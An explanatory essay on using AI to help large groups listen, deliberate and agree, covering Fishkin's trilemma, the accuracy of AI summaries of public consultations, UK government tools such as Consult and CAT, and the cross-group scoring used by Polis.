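# AI as infrastructure for collective listening and deliberation

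## Background: why large groups struggle to listen and deliberate

Most AI safety research is about how people can supervise AI systems by testing them before release, monitoring them in use and correcting them when they don't behave as intended. A smaller body of work examines whether AI can help large groups of people listen to one another, reason together and reach agreements. This work draws on political theory and public consultation as much as on computer science. The systems involved include software that summarises thousands of public comments, programs that draft statements a divided group might accept, and agents that vote or bargain on behalf of one person.

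Two overviews of AI safety research give collective decision-making a small place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out a research programme in four parts: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems in use, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. In the hardest kind of supervision, called "scalable oversight", researchers look for ways less capable systems could oversee more capable ones. Collective decision-making comes up mainly under "pluralistic alignment", which deals with people's disagreements about how AI should behave. Voting is one accepted way to settle them. Most headings in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of some 800 links, concern understanding, testing or controlling models.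 A much smaller group, "multi-agent first", includes work on deriving an AI's values from idealised civic deliberation.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguished alignment, a "vertical" problem between an AI and whoever it works for, from cooperation, a "horizontal" problem among many parties with their own interests. Its list of tools for human cooperation already included translation, reputation systems and algorithms for group decisions.

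Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person checks what an automated system does. In *Democratization*, Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister (2016–2024), wants to take people out of the loop of AI and "put AI into the loop of humanity", where it would increase "the bandwidth of human listening and agency". Tang was arguing against the idea that democratising AI means spreading access to computing power, which is a narrower target than AI safety research. But the phrase has a wider use, because it describes AI helping people instead of people helping AI.

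### Listening, aggregation, deliberation and coordination

Suppose a town can afford one new bus route. It could run east, past the hospital, or west, past the industrial estate.

The simplest method is a poll. Every resident ticks east or west, the council counts the votes, and east wins with 54 per cent. This is aggregation, which combines preferences that people already hold without requiring anyone to give or hear a reason. The count also leaves out who would use the bus and what else they want. Perhaps most of the eastern voters own cars and would never take the bus, and perhaps many western voters wanted an earlier bus more than a different road. Tang calls present-day democracy a "low-bandwidth technology" for a similar reason, since a vote every few years is "a very thin stream of data".

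Or the council could pick forty residents by lottery and invite them to spend two weekends on the question. They hear from the bus operator, a night-shift nurse and a warehouse manager, and they argue. Some who arrived in favour of the eastern route switch when they learn that the hospital already runs a shuttle. This is deliberation, an exchange of reasons among people who may change their minds because of what they hear. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI*, say it requires citizens to justify their claims about what the group should do and to listen attentively and respectfully to everyone else.

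A deal between the districts would be different. The east gets the bus, and in return its councillors vote for the west's new library, with a clause that moves the route if they break their promise. Nobody has changed their mind about which route is better. This is coordination, in which people or groups choose actions that fit together, here through bargaining and a binding agreement. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for deciding who does what and in which order, and uses "cooperation" for incentives. Drivers, for example, need a rule about which side of the road to use and a reason to follow it when they could gain by overtaking. The broad sense of coordination covers both, because a bus deal is worth little to one district if the other can gain by breaking it.

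Listening can come before any of these. The council asks residents to describe, in their own words, the journeys they can't currently make. Staff organize the replies so the council can use them, and the council then states publicly what it will do about them. This response is part of what listening means, so collecting replies without responding doesn't count.

Real processes mix these activities (an assembly often ends in a vote), but a tool that helps with one may not help with another. On the platform Polis, for example, people vote on one another's short statements. McKinney and Chwalisz think Polis is useful, but they classify it as closer to opinion-mapping than to deliberation when organisers use it alone.

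### The limit of attention

Forty people can hear each other out over two weekends. Ten thousand can't, and the reason is mostly arithmetic.

In early 2025, the US government asked the public what should go into its plan for AI policy and received more than 10,000 comments in seven weeks, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Even if each comment were only 200 words long, together they would exceed two million words. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need about 140 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read all the comments.

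A government can manage 133 hours of reading, since five officials could finish it in a week. It is much harder for members of the public to hear each other. Twelve people can read each other's comments in under ten minutes, but if all 10,000 participants read everything, they spend about 1.3 million hours in total, or roughly 670 working years. If *N* people each write *w* words and read *r* words a minute, one reader needs *Nw/r* minutes and the whole group needs *N²w/r*. Ten times as many participants therefore means ten times the work for an official and a hundred times the work for the public.

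Spoken discussion scales badly because only one person can usefully talk at a time. If everyone speaks for three minutes, a group of twelve needs 36 minutes and a group of 10,000 needs 500 hours. Large deliberative events therefore split into small tables, and people at one table mostly don't know what people at the others said.

Reading time isn't the only thing that goes wrong, though, and the same consultation is a good illustration. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from the privacy profession's international association, counted 755 comments from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all of the individuals raised the risk of copyright infringement in the training of AI models. The plan that came out in July 2025 did not mention copyright. It is hard to believe that nobody noticed a complaint that common, and President Trump did discuss copyright in the speech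 announcing the plan. So this looks like a failure to answer more than a failure to read, and faster reading would not have fixed it. (The IAPP's own comparison of the plan with the comments concentrated on the 755 organisations.)

Organisers have traditionally coped by limiting the input they collect, but each method has drawbacks. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that focus groups are too small to be representative, door-to-door canvassing is slow and expensive, and polls restrict people to a few judgments and are sensitive to wording. Organisers can avoid limiting input if they take much longer. When patients and doctors objected to the US rules for allocating donor kidneys, many rounds of public consultation led, after twenty years, to a new ten-variable formula that both groups widely praised.

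### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the resulting choice its best-known form. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) starts from three principles: political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation (most of the population takes part), and deliberation. The trilemma is that familiar democratic institutions that secure any two routinely undermine the third.

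Fishkin's argument relies heavily on "rational ignorance", an idea from Anthony Downs's 1957 work. If a citizen has one voice in millions, hours of study on a complicated issue will make no appreciable difference to the outcome, so most people sensibly spend the time on something else. Achieving any two of political equality, mass participation and deliberation therefore undermines the third. If everyone has an equal vote, most will cast it without much thought. If everyone is invited to deliberate, the few who accept will be unlike the rest of the population. If a random sample deliberates under good conditions, almost everyone is left out.

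| Institution | Political equality | Mass participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Yes, one vote each | Yes | Little |
| Open comment period | No, contributors select themselves | Yes, in principle | Little |
| Deliberative poll | Yes, through random sampling | No, usually a few hundred people | Yes |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, through a lottery | No, typically 50 to 200 people | Yes |

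A well-designed institution can achieve at best two of the trilemma's three goals. The open comment period does worse, because it gives up equality and gets hardly any deliberation in return. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe participants who broadcast their views without engaging with the alternatives, and agencies that struggle to find useful information in large and often duplicative volumes of text.

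The bottom two rows are both "mini-publics", small groups that stand in for a population. In a citizens' assembly, organisers select residents by lottery, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. Members learn about the topic from experts, interested parties and witnesses, deliberate with the help of trained facilitators, and write recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a method Fishkin devised in 1988, organisers poll a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. This measures how their opinions change and doesn't require them to agree on a text. According to The Creative Process, a podcast that interviewed Fishkin, there have been more than 150 deliberative polls so far.

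Deliberation can change people's opinions substantially. When Japan was considering whether to privatise its pension system in 2011, support among participants in a deliberative poll fell from 69 to 29 per cent once they had thought about carrying the investment risk themselves.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont sees this kind of shift as the problem. Someone who favoured privatisation and wasn't in the room can't know whether they would have switched too, and she sees no reason why they should defer blindly to the people who did. Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind, because a well-run poll also brings out the reasons for the change. He adds that society has to decide one way or the other, and that it is odd to prefer the majority that hadn't thought about it. He seems right about which opinion is better informed, but Lafont's complaint is about who took part, and Fishkin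 partly concedes it when he calls mini-publics a second-best solution. Their claim to equality is also limited. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but assemblies take a lot of time, and Tessler and colleagues warn that people with more time and resources can end up over-represented.

Fishkin's first-best solution is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state pays citizens to deliberate in local gatherings of 500, each split into groups of about a dozen. He proposed it with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman in 2004, and critics called it utopian because of the cost. Fishkin imagines hundreds of thousands of gatherings with some forty moderators each, which means millions of moderators in total. By 2020 he was working with Stanford engineers on an automated moderator for online groups. On his account, the trilemma is a practical limit of existing institutions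 and their running costs rather than a logical necessity, so a cheap enough substitute for scarce human labour could loosen it.

### What a language model adds

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can read, translate, draft and converse in ordinary language. Using one to serve each additional participant costs little compared with a facilitator's wage. Enríquez and colleagues note that the price of running models at a given level of quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. *The Algorithmic Hand (2025)* even suggests that AI may change the basic economics of collective action.

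How much of the trilemma this addresses depends on what one means by scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that AI synthesis lets consultations involve tens of thousands of people while keeping the structure of small-group deliberation. Involving that many people is plausible, since a short summary replaces 133 hours of reading. The claim about keeping the structure needs more support, because a resident who reads a good summary learns what others think without having to answer any of them. Summaries also don't remove rational ignorance. Becoming informed takes less effort, but each person is still only one voice among millions. McKinney and Chwalisz add that the number of people in a process is only one dimension of scale, along with the level of government, the number of processes, the quality of discussion, and its influence on decisions. They doubt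 that AI has an obvious role in increasing that influence, which in their experience depends on relationships with the people in power.

Using AI this way also brings back the problem of supervising it. Several of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from individual opinions, address this problem in a paper by Tessler and colleagues. The paper points out that a statement that draws on 1,000 opinions is already difficult to evaluate. The model might have invented some of the opinions, and reading all 1,000 to check would take a person about thirteen hours if each were 200 words long. Tessler and colleagues class this as a scalable oversight problem, the same problem that concerns researchers who worry about very capable AI.

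## Listening at scale and the accuracy of AI summaries

Listening at scale combines the three steps from the earlier bus example: open expression, a usable account of what people said (synthesis), and an answer from someone with power. Tang and civic technologists in Japan call this "broad listening", the reverse of broadcasting. A council that explains why it can't afford an earlier bus has still answered, even though it hasn't done what people asked.

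AI has greatly reduced the work of synthesizing what people say, and most of the evidence is about how well it does this. But listening requires more than an accurate summary. People must also be able to speak freely, and someone must respond. Some familiar practices don't meet these requirements.

### Four hard cases

An opinion poll falls short of listening because the pollster writes the possible answers. In the town's poll, a resident who wanted an earlier bus could only tick east or west. A comment box at the end brings the poll closer to listening if someone reads the comments and responds.

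A public consultation lets people speak freely but achieves nothing else if nobody reads the responses or an AI summary of them. This neglect isn't always accidental. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, the governance scholar Beth Noveck blames a post-war view of the public as incapable, which led institutions to design consultations more as public relations than as attempts to share power.

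Government monitoring of social media is harder to classify. The posts are in people's own words, and software can sort them as easily as consultation replies, but the people who wrote them were talking to friends, not to the state. If a transport office reads complaints about a late bus, changes the timetable and publicly explains why, it seems fair to call that listening. If the police read the same posts to find out who is organising a protest, that is surveillance, however accurate the summary. It also damages expression, since people will write less freely if they expect the police to read their posts.

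A chatbot that is patient and asks good questions may make people feel heard and leave them happier, even if no one with power ever learns what they said. Whether people feel heard is worth measuring, but a council can't use it to tell whether anyone listened.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer is a language model with a list of topics and instructions for following up. It reads each answer and composes the next question. If someone writes "the buses are useless", the next question can be about which bus, or what time of day. A comment form doesn't allow this kind of follow-up. Human interviewers could do it, but a council couldn't afford 10,000 interviews.

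Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human or a small open model running on local computers. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65 per cent more text per interview. Individual answers were, if anything, longer with the human interviewers, although that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

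So the extra text came from extra questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes an interviewing platform and a very similar pilot (possibly the same interviews), attributes the extra questions to the AI's speed, since human interviewers need time to think of a question and type it. Relevance averaged 4.9 out of 5 with both kinds of interviewer. Specificity averaged 3.8 with humans and 3.5 with the AI. That difference wasn't significant either, but a small pilot could easily miss a real one.

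Neither paper compared AI interviews with forms. The case for an advantage over forms is that if more questions produce more text, an interviewer who keeps asking should get more than a single text box does. That seems likely, but more text isn't necessarily better information. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) analyses 343 interview transcripts from 14 research projects and finds that the best predictor of a good answer is its relevance to a key research question. Clarity didn't predict quality, and neither did a common statistical measure of how surprising the words are.

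That finding also points to the risk of steering. An interviewer who pursues relevance keeps returning people to what the researcher wanted to know, whereas listening should bring out what the organiser didn't think to ask. An interviewer who asks "What would make you feel safer on the bus?" has already assumed that safety is the problem. Human interviewers steer too, but each member of a team of forty will do it slightly differently. A single model with one set of instructions may push all 10,000 conversations the same way, in which case collecting more of them won't average out the bias.

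AI interviews also introduce selection bias. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a test of an AI that conducts surveys by phone, 86 per cent of respondents described the experience as neutral or positive. That figure includes only people who completed the survey, which in its full version had 123 questions and took half an hour, so it leaves out anyone who hung up. Response rates may also depend on the survey's length and the quality of the AI interviewer. In Rogers and Carlsen's experiment, only students talking to the AI skipped questions, perhaps because they felt freer to refuse or cared less about being rude to a machine. Either way, a consultation that offers only an AI interview will over-represent people who don't mind one.

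### From comments to a report

The synthesis pipeline handles the extra reading that longer answers create. Two open-source programs, Talk to the City and Sensemaker, show how it works. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) describes the first, and Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes the second. Jigsaw is an incubator within Google, and organisers in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used its software in 2025. Suppose a resident writes, "I work nights at the hospital, the last bus goes before my shift starts, and the fares are a joke."

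1. The organiser collects the responses, usually in a spreadsheet with one row per person. Talk to the City also accepts recordings and the results of other surveys.
2. A language model extracts single claims. The resident's comment becomes two: the last bus leaves too early for night staff, and fares are too high. Sensemaker leaves out this step and sorts whole statements.
3. The model groups similar claims into topics and subtopics, such as "timetable" and, under it, "late services", and merges near-duplicates.
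4. The software counts how many people raised each topic.
5. The model writes summaries. Sensemaker prompts Google's Gemini to summarise each subtopic using only the statements in it, and then to write an overview from those summaries.
6. The software links findings to their sources. In a Talk to the City report, a reader can open a topic, see the claims in it and read the quotations behind each claim.

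Everything after step 2 depends on the claims. If the model reduces the comment to "wants better buses", it omits the night shift, and no later step can recover that detail. Grouping can also lose detail by putting people who want later buses together with people who want more buses. The organiser also affects the result, because Talk to the City lets whoever creates a report suggest the top-level themes and change the number of groups. With ten groups instead of forty, a small concern is much less likely to get its own heading.

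The AI Objectives Institute checked 529 claims that Talk to the City had extracted from interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Reviewers flagged 26 claims (4.91 per cent) as inaccurate or misplaced, or removed them. After correcting what they could, they had removed 15 (2.84 per cent). The model also used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. Across reports so far, up to 10 per cent of extracted opinions were redundant or placed under the wrong topic.

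These error rates are fairly low, but they only cover claims that appeared in the report. Counting the claims it should have included but didn't would mean going back to the interviews. Similarly, source links make it easy to catch an invented claim, because the linked quotation won't support it, but they don't reveal omissions.

### Synthesis as lossy compression

In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy in August 2026, Beth Noveck argues that every automated synthesis is a form of compression, and that the choice of what to compress determines what institutions come to know. Some computer files are compressed losslessly, so the original can be recovered exactly. Saving a photograph as a JPEG makes it smaller by discarding detail that the eye rarely notices. A report on a consultation is much more like the JPEG. Cutting two million words to 4,000 leaves one word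 for every 500, so any method of summarising will lose most of what people wrote.

Whether a summary keeps a small group's concern can depend on how its loss is measured. Suppose *d* measures, from 0 to 1, how badly a summary represents one person's comment, and the summary's overall loss is the average of *d* over everyone. Completely omitting a concern that appears in 2 per cent of comments then adds at most 0.02 to the loss. Aiming for a low average can therefore leave small groups out of the summary without any hostility towards them, because omitting their concerns barely raises the loss. If the loss is instead the average *d* within the worst-represented group, the same omission gets the worst possible score of 1.

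Noveck proposes five standards for AI-assisted listening. The right-hand column applies them to the bus consultation.

| Standard | A way to fail it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | The report records a demand for "more buses" when people asked for later ones |
| Preservation of plurality and disagreement | The report describes broad support for the eastern route and leaves out the estate's objections |
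| Traceability to the underlying evidence | A councillor can't find the comments behind a finding |
| Contestability by the people represented | A nurse sees that the report misreads her comment and has no way to correct it |
| Connection to consequential decisions | The council publishes the report after signing the bus contract |

Because of the last of these, a technically excellent summary does not count as listening on its own. Noveck warns that engagement without action becomes "performative listening" and produces cynicism instead of trust.

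Fidelity and plurality can also conflict. *WARP* (2026), which deals with AI answers about a community's opinions, includes one set of instructions for judging fairness under which an answer is misleading if it gives a 10 per cent minority and a 70 per cent majority equal weight. Readers should know which view is common, but strict proportion would give a 2 per cent concern one line in fifty, which is less than a line in a short report. The simplest solution is to report rare views with their numbers. For example, "About 200 of 10,000 comments mention flooding on Mill Lane" preserves the concern without exaggerating its support.

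### Which views get lost

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) is the largest controlled test of these losses. Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, tariffs and refugee policy. Another 4,500 people wrote their own view and then rated an AI summary on whether it represented that view, was informative and neutral, and was fit for policymakers to use. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

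All 18 scored between 0.55 and 0.62, or roughly 3.4 to 4 on the original five-point scale. Scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. Minority opinions scored lower. On the tariff question, with 1,000 opinions as input, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them got representation scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else. Across all ten topics, opinions that software identified as having unusual content scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, compared with a gap of 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions.

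These gaps are consistent but not enormous, since 0.036 is about three tenths of a point on the five-point scale. The scoring model is also imprecise. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than its size, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. It is also hard to define "the minority" to protect, because people who felt they were in a minority and people with unusual opinions were mostly different people, with an overlap below 10 per cent. For example, someone who linked tariffs to conversations about race had an unusual opinion but didn't feel in the minority, while someone who was unsure about tariffs felt alone even though many others gave similar answers.

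Whether the order of comments affects AI summaries is less clear than later citations suggest. Zhu and colleagues tested two models with 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments at any position. Yet their introduction lists order bias among the findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites them as showing that summaries are sensitive to input order. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) does find an order effect in summaries of parliamentary debates, which tend to leave out speakers from the middle. Instructing the model to be fair didn't help, but summarising the debate in stages reduced the effect. The two results could both be right, because speakers in a debate reply to one another in sequence, while a set of comments has no such order. Organisers could easily check for an order effect by shuffling the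 comments and running the summary again.

A test on a real consultation gives more dramatic numbers, which need some care. Canada's government asked the public about its AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials processed them with several language models and human review. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official six-sentence summaries of two topics with the 5,253 responses behind them. The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of person *i*'s response and *sⱼ* that of summary sentence *j*, the person's coverage is the similarity to the closest sentence:

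*c(i)* = max*ⱼ* cos(*eᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

Mahajan counts people as "effectively excluded" if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By that measure, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of people on education and 15.3 per cent on trust in AI. But about 16 per cent of cases in any bell-shaped distribution fall below that line, so even an excellent summary could produce nearly the same figures. They are therefore weak evidence of how many people the government left out.

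The differences in exclusion between groups are more informative. In a cluster labelled as distrusting technology and its oversight, 88 per cent of the 193 people fell below the line, compared with none of the 503 people who wrote about building public trust in AI. On education, the figures were 79 per cent for critics of how schools adopt technology and zero for people who wrote about workforce skills. The same clusters were disadvantaged when two other embedding models were used. However, a cluster of sceptics about AI in education had almost no exclusion, while half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the line, so Mahajan goes a little too far in calling the pattern of excluded dissent "unambiguous".

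Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen responses covered public responses 8 to 9 per cent better than the official summaries did. Some of that gap may reflect style, because members of the public write more like each other than like civil servants. Short and unusual answers had lower coverage. In the audit's clearest example, the official summary misrepresented respondents' views. According to the summary, people emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training", but the respondents whose answers were closest to that sentence wanted the humanities to replace AI-focused training altogether. A reader of the summary would think they supported a balanced curriculum.

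*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that prompting a model to work out how common each view is before summarising can improve coverage of minority opinions. Small models benefit less consistently, because they may get the count wrong.

### The UK government's tests of Consult

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. DSIT's *Consult*, the science and technology department's official record of the tool, describes the stages. A model classifies each response by whether it agrees with the proposal, generates topics, merges duplicates and rewords the topics neutrally. Policy staff then review the list of topics and can change it before the model maps every response to one or more of the final topics.

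The evaluations measure agreement between Consult and human reviewers with an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool finds. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and the tool assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

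Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a test of the AI tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Consult performed about equally well for people with and without disabilities.

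This doesn't show that Consult is better than a person, because the reviewers saw Consult's themes and corrected them rather than working from scratch. Seeing the themes first pulls the reviewers' answers towards the tool's. Two people who separately correct the same draft will also tend to end up further from each other than from the draft. The Department for Transport tested its own tool, CAT, both with reviewers who corrected its output and with reviewers who worked from scratch, and the difference was large.

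| Test | Did reviewers start from the tool's answers? | Tool against people (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| CAT, blind test | No | 0.75 |

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that in a blind test CAT found about 75 per cent of the themes that human analysts had found, compared with 90 per cent in live use. The two tests used different questions, so the gap isn't all due to reviewers deferring to the tool, but the blind results are the better guide to how the software would do alone. Where the department could make the comparison, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

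Consult's scores on responses from an organised campaign varied widely with the set-up. In the first round of checking, it scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between rounds is hard to treat as a stable measure.

Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for around £240. It agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The savings are much more credible. The Department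 for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

All of these scores depend on the list of themes, because the software can't assign a response to a theme that isn't on it. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times and Consult did so 47 times. The staff later judged that Consult's original long list had covered most of the responses marked "Other". Consult had condensed that list before the staff reviewed it. They could see both versions but didn't put the missing themes back, and they found the review exhausting.

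In the disability benefits test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that the list had no common gaps, but it still means that some 3,200 responses made a substantive point that fitted no theme. When the evaluators checked whether Consult ranked the themes correctly, they left out every theme that applied to fewer than 5 per cent of responses, since small changes in frequency would have moved those themes a long way in the ranking. This was a sensible statistical choice, but it means that the test does not show how well Consult ranks rare concerns.

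### A concern in 200 comments out of 10,000

Suppose a city receives 10,000 comments on a new transport plan, and 200 of them warn that it will cut off one neighbourhood's only safe route to school. How likely is the city to find out?

Human analysis can also miss the school route. If 2 per cent of comments mention it and an official reads a random sample of 50, the chance that none of those 50 mentions it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is about 37 per cent, and a single comment is easy to dismiss as one person's grievance. That leaves only about a one in four chance of seeing the concern at least twice. The chance of missing it entirely falls to 13 per cent with 100 comments and 2 per cent with 200. Samples of that size are realistic for manual analysis, since the Department for Transport's guidance recommends building a list of themes from 100 to 200 responses.

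An AI tool that reads all 10,000 comments avoids this sampling error, but it can omit the concern more consistently. A new sample might include the concern, whereas a report that lists only the ten most frequent themes, the tenth of which appears in 5 per cent of comments, will omit the less common concern about the school route every time someone runs the software. Doubling the number of comments won't change that if the proportions stay the same.

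The most effective fix is to ask where people live and report the results by neighbourhood. Suppose the affected neighbourhood sent 400 comments, of which 200 mention the route. The route then appears in 50 per cent of the neighbourhood's comments, compared with 2 per cent of all comments, so it would probably top the local list. An official who read only ten random comments from each neighbourhood would miss it about once in a thousand times. This works because the concern is local. If the 200 comments came from night-shift workers across the city, grouping comments by address wouldn't reveal the concern, and the organiser would have to know in advance to ask about working hours.

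To find concerns that nobody anticipated, the city needs a separate search for rare themes. CAT does this by extracting what the Department for Transport calls "golden insights" alongside the main themes. Staff should also read the comments that fit no theme, though the tool's use of "Other" is a poor guide to which comments those are. An organiser could test the pipeline beforehand by adding 200 invented comments about an imaginary problem to a copy of the data and checking whether the problem appears in the report.

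Residents may be the best check on omissions, since they know what they wrote. If the city publishes a draft with a searchable list of claims, any of the 200 can check for the school route and object if it's missing. NCDD's *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation*, from a network of dialogue practitioners, describes proposals for participants to review summaries and for independent tests that disqualify a tool if it omits dissenting views. Objecting takes time and confidence, so residents' review shouldn't replace the neighbourhood breakdown.

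None of these methods can determine how much weight the concern deserves. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the Department for Transport warns that the frequency of a theme doesn't measure public opinion or show how important the theme is for policy. If the plan does cut off the only safe route to school, one comment pointing this out would have been enough reason to check the map.

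## Agreement found in votes: Polis and cross-group agreement

A council that reads a good summary of 10,000 comments can learn how many people raised a concern, but not how many others would support acting on it. Someone who wrote about fares might care just as much about the school route but not have thought of it. The council can find out by showing people one another's comments and letting them vote on them.

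Polis, an open-source platform that dates from 2012, works this way. Governments, journalists and campaigners have used it in many countries, most famously in Taiwan. Its developers wanted to find cross-group agreement, meaning statements that people with otherwise different opinions support. Systems that reward such agreement are often called "bridging" systems.

### From votes to opinion groups

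An organiser posts a question, usually with a few "seed" statements. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. Nobody can reply to anyone. A person who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one, but can't insult its author, which removes most of the appeal of trolling. However, there is little deliberation, because nobody can ask what a statement means or explain what is wrong with it.

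*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software analyses votes. The software puts them in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most of the matrix is empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

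Next, the software reduces the matrix to a flat map using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which people differ most. If residents who want cycle lanes also tend to want higher parking charges and to oppose a bypass, one axis can represent all three opinions. People who voted on only a few statements would land too near the centre, because their rows consist mostly of averages, so the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*Cₚ*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements.

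The software then divides the points on the map into opinion groups with *k*-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, recalculates the centres and repeats. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups.

The order in which people see statements is random but weighted. If *N* people have voted on a statement, its weight is

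[*P*(agree) × (1 − *P*(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

*P*(agree) and *P*(pass) are the estimated shares of participants who agree and pass. *E* is larger for statements that help place people on the map. The last factor starts at 9 and falls to 2 by the fifteenth vote, which helps new statements get noticed. After that, a statement that few people agree with appears less and less often unless it helps distinguish the groups.

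### The cross-group score

For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member would agree with a statement, and then multiplies the estimates together. If *A* members of group *g* agree out of the *N* who voted on it, the estimate and the score are

*P*(*g*) = (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*)

Score = *P*(1) × *P*(2) × … × *P*(*k*)

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half before anyone votes, and stop a couple of early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagree vote does.

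Suppose 100 residents vote in the bus consultation and the software finds one group of 80 and another of 20. The first statement is "Send the new bus past the hospital". All 80 people in the large group agree and nobody in the small group does. The second is "Start the first bus an hour earlier", which 56 people in the large group and 14 in the small group support.

| Statement | Overall support | Large group | Small group | Score |
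|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital route | 80% | 81/82 ≈ 0.99 | 1/22 ≈ 0.05 | about 0.04 |
| Earlier bus | 70% | 57/82 ≈ 0.70 | 15/22 ≈ 0.68 | about 0.47 |

The hospital route would win an ordinary vote, but the earlier bus scores about ten times higher because the score is a product, and one factor near zero makes the product small however high the others are. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains that the score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even one small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it. The designers would rather find a statement with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group than let a couple of large groups get their way.

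This is a choice about values, and it reduces political equality. One extra supporter in the small group raises the earlier bus's score almost four times as much as one in the large group. People who think every vote should count the same have a reason to object if a council uses the score to make decisions. Using the score to choose what to discuss first is easier to defend.

The product can also score a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that a majority of each group supports, even when overall support is the same. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of participants, and 60 per cent of all participants support a statement. If support is 60 per cent in both groups, the score (without the added 1 and 2) is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the whole smaller group and only three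 sevenths of the larger group support it, the score rises to 0.43.

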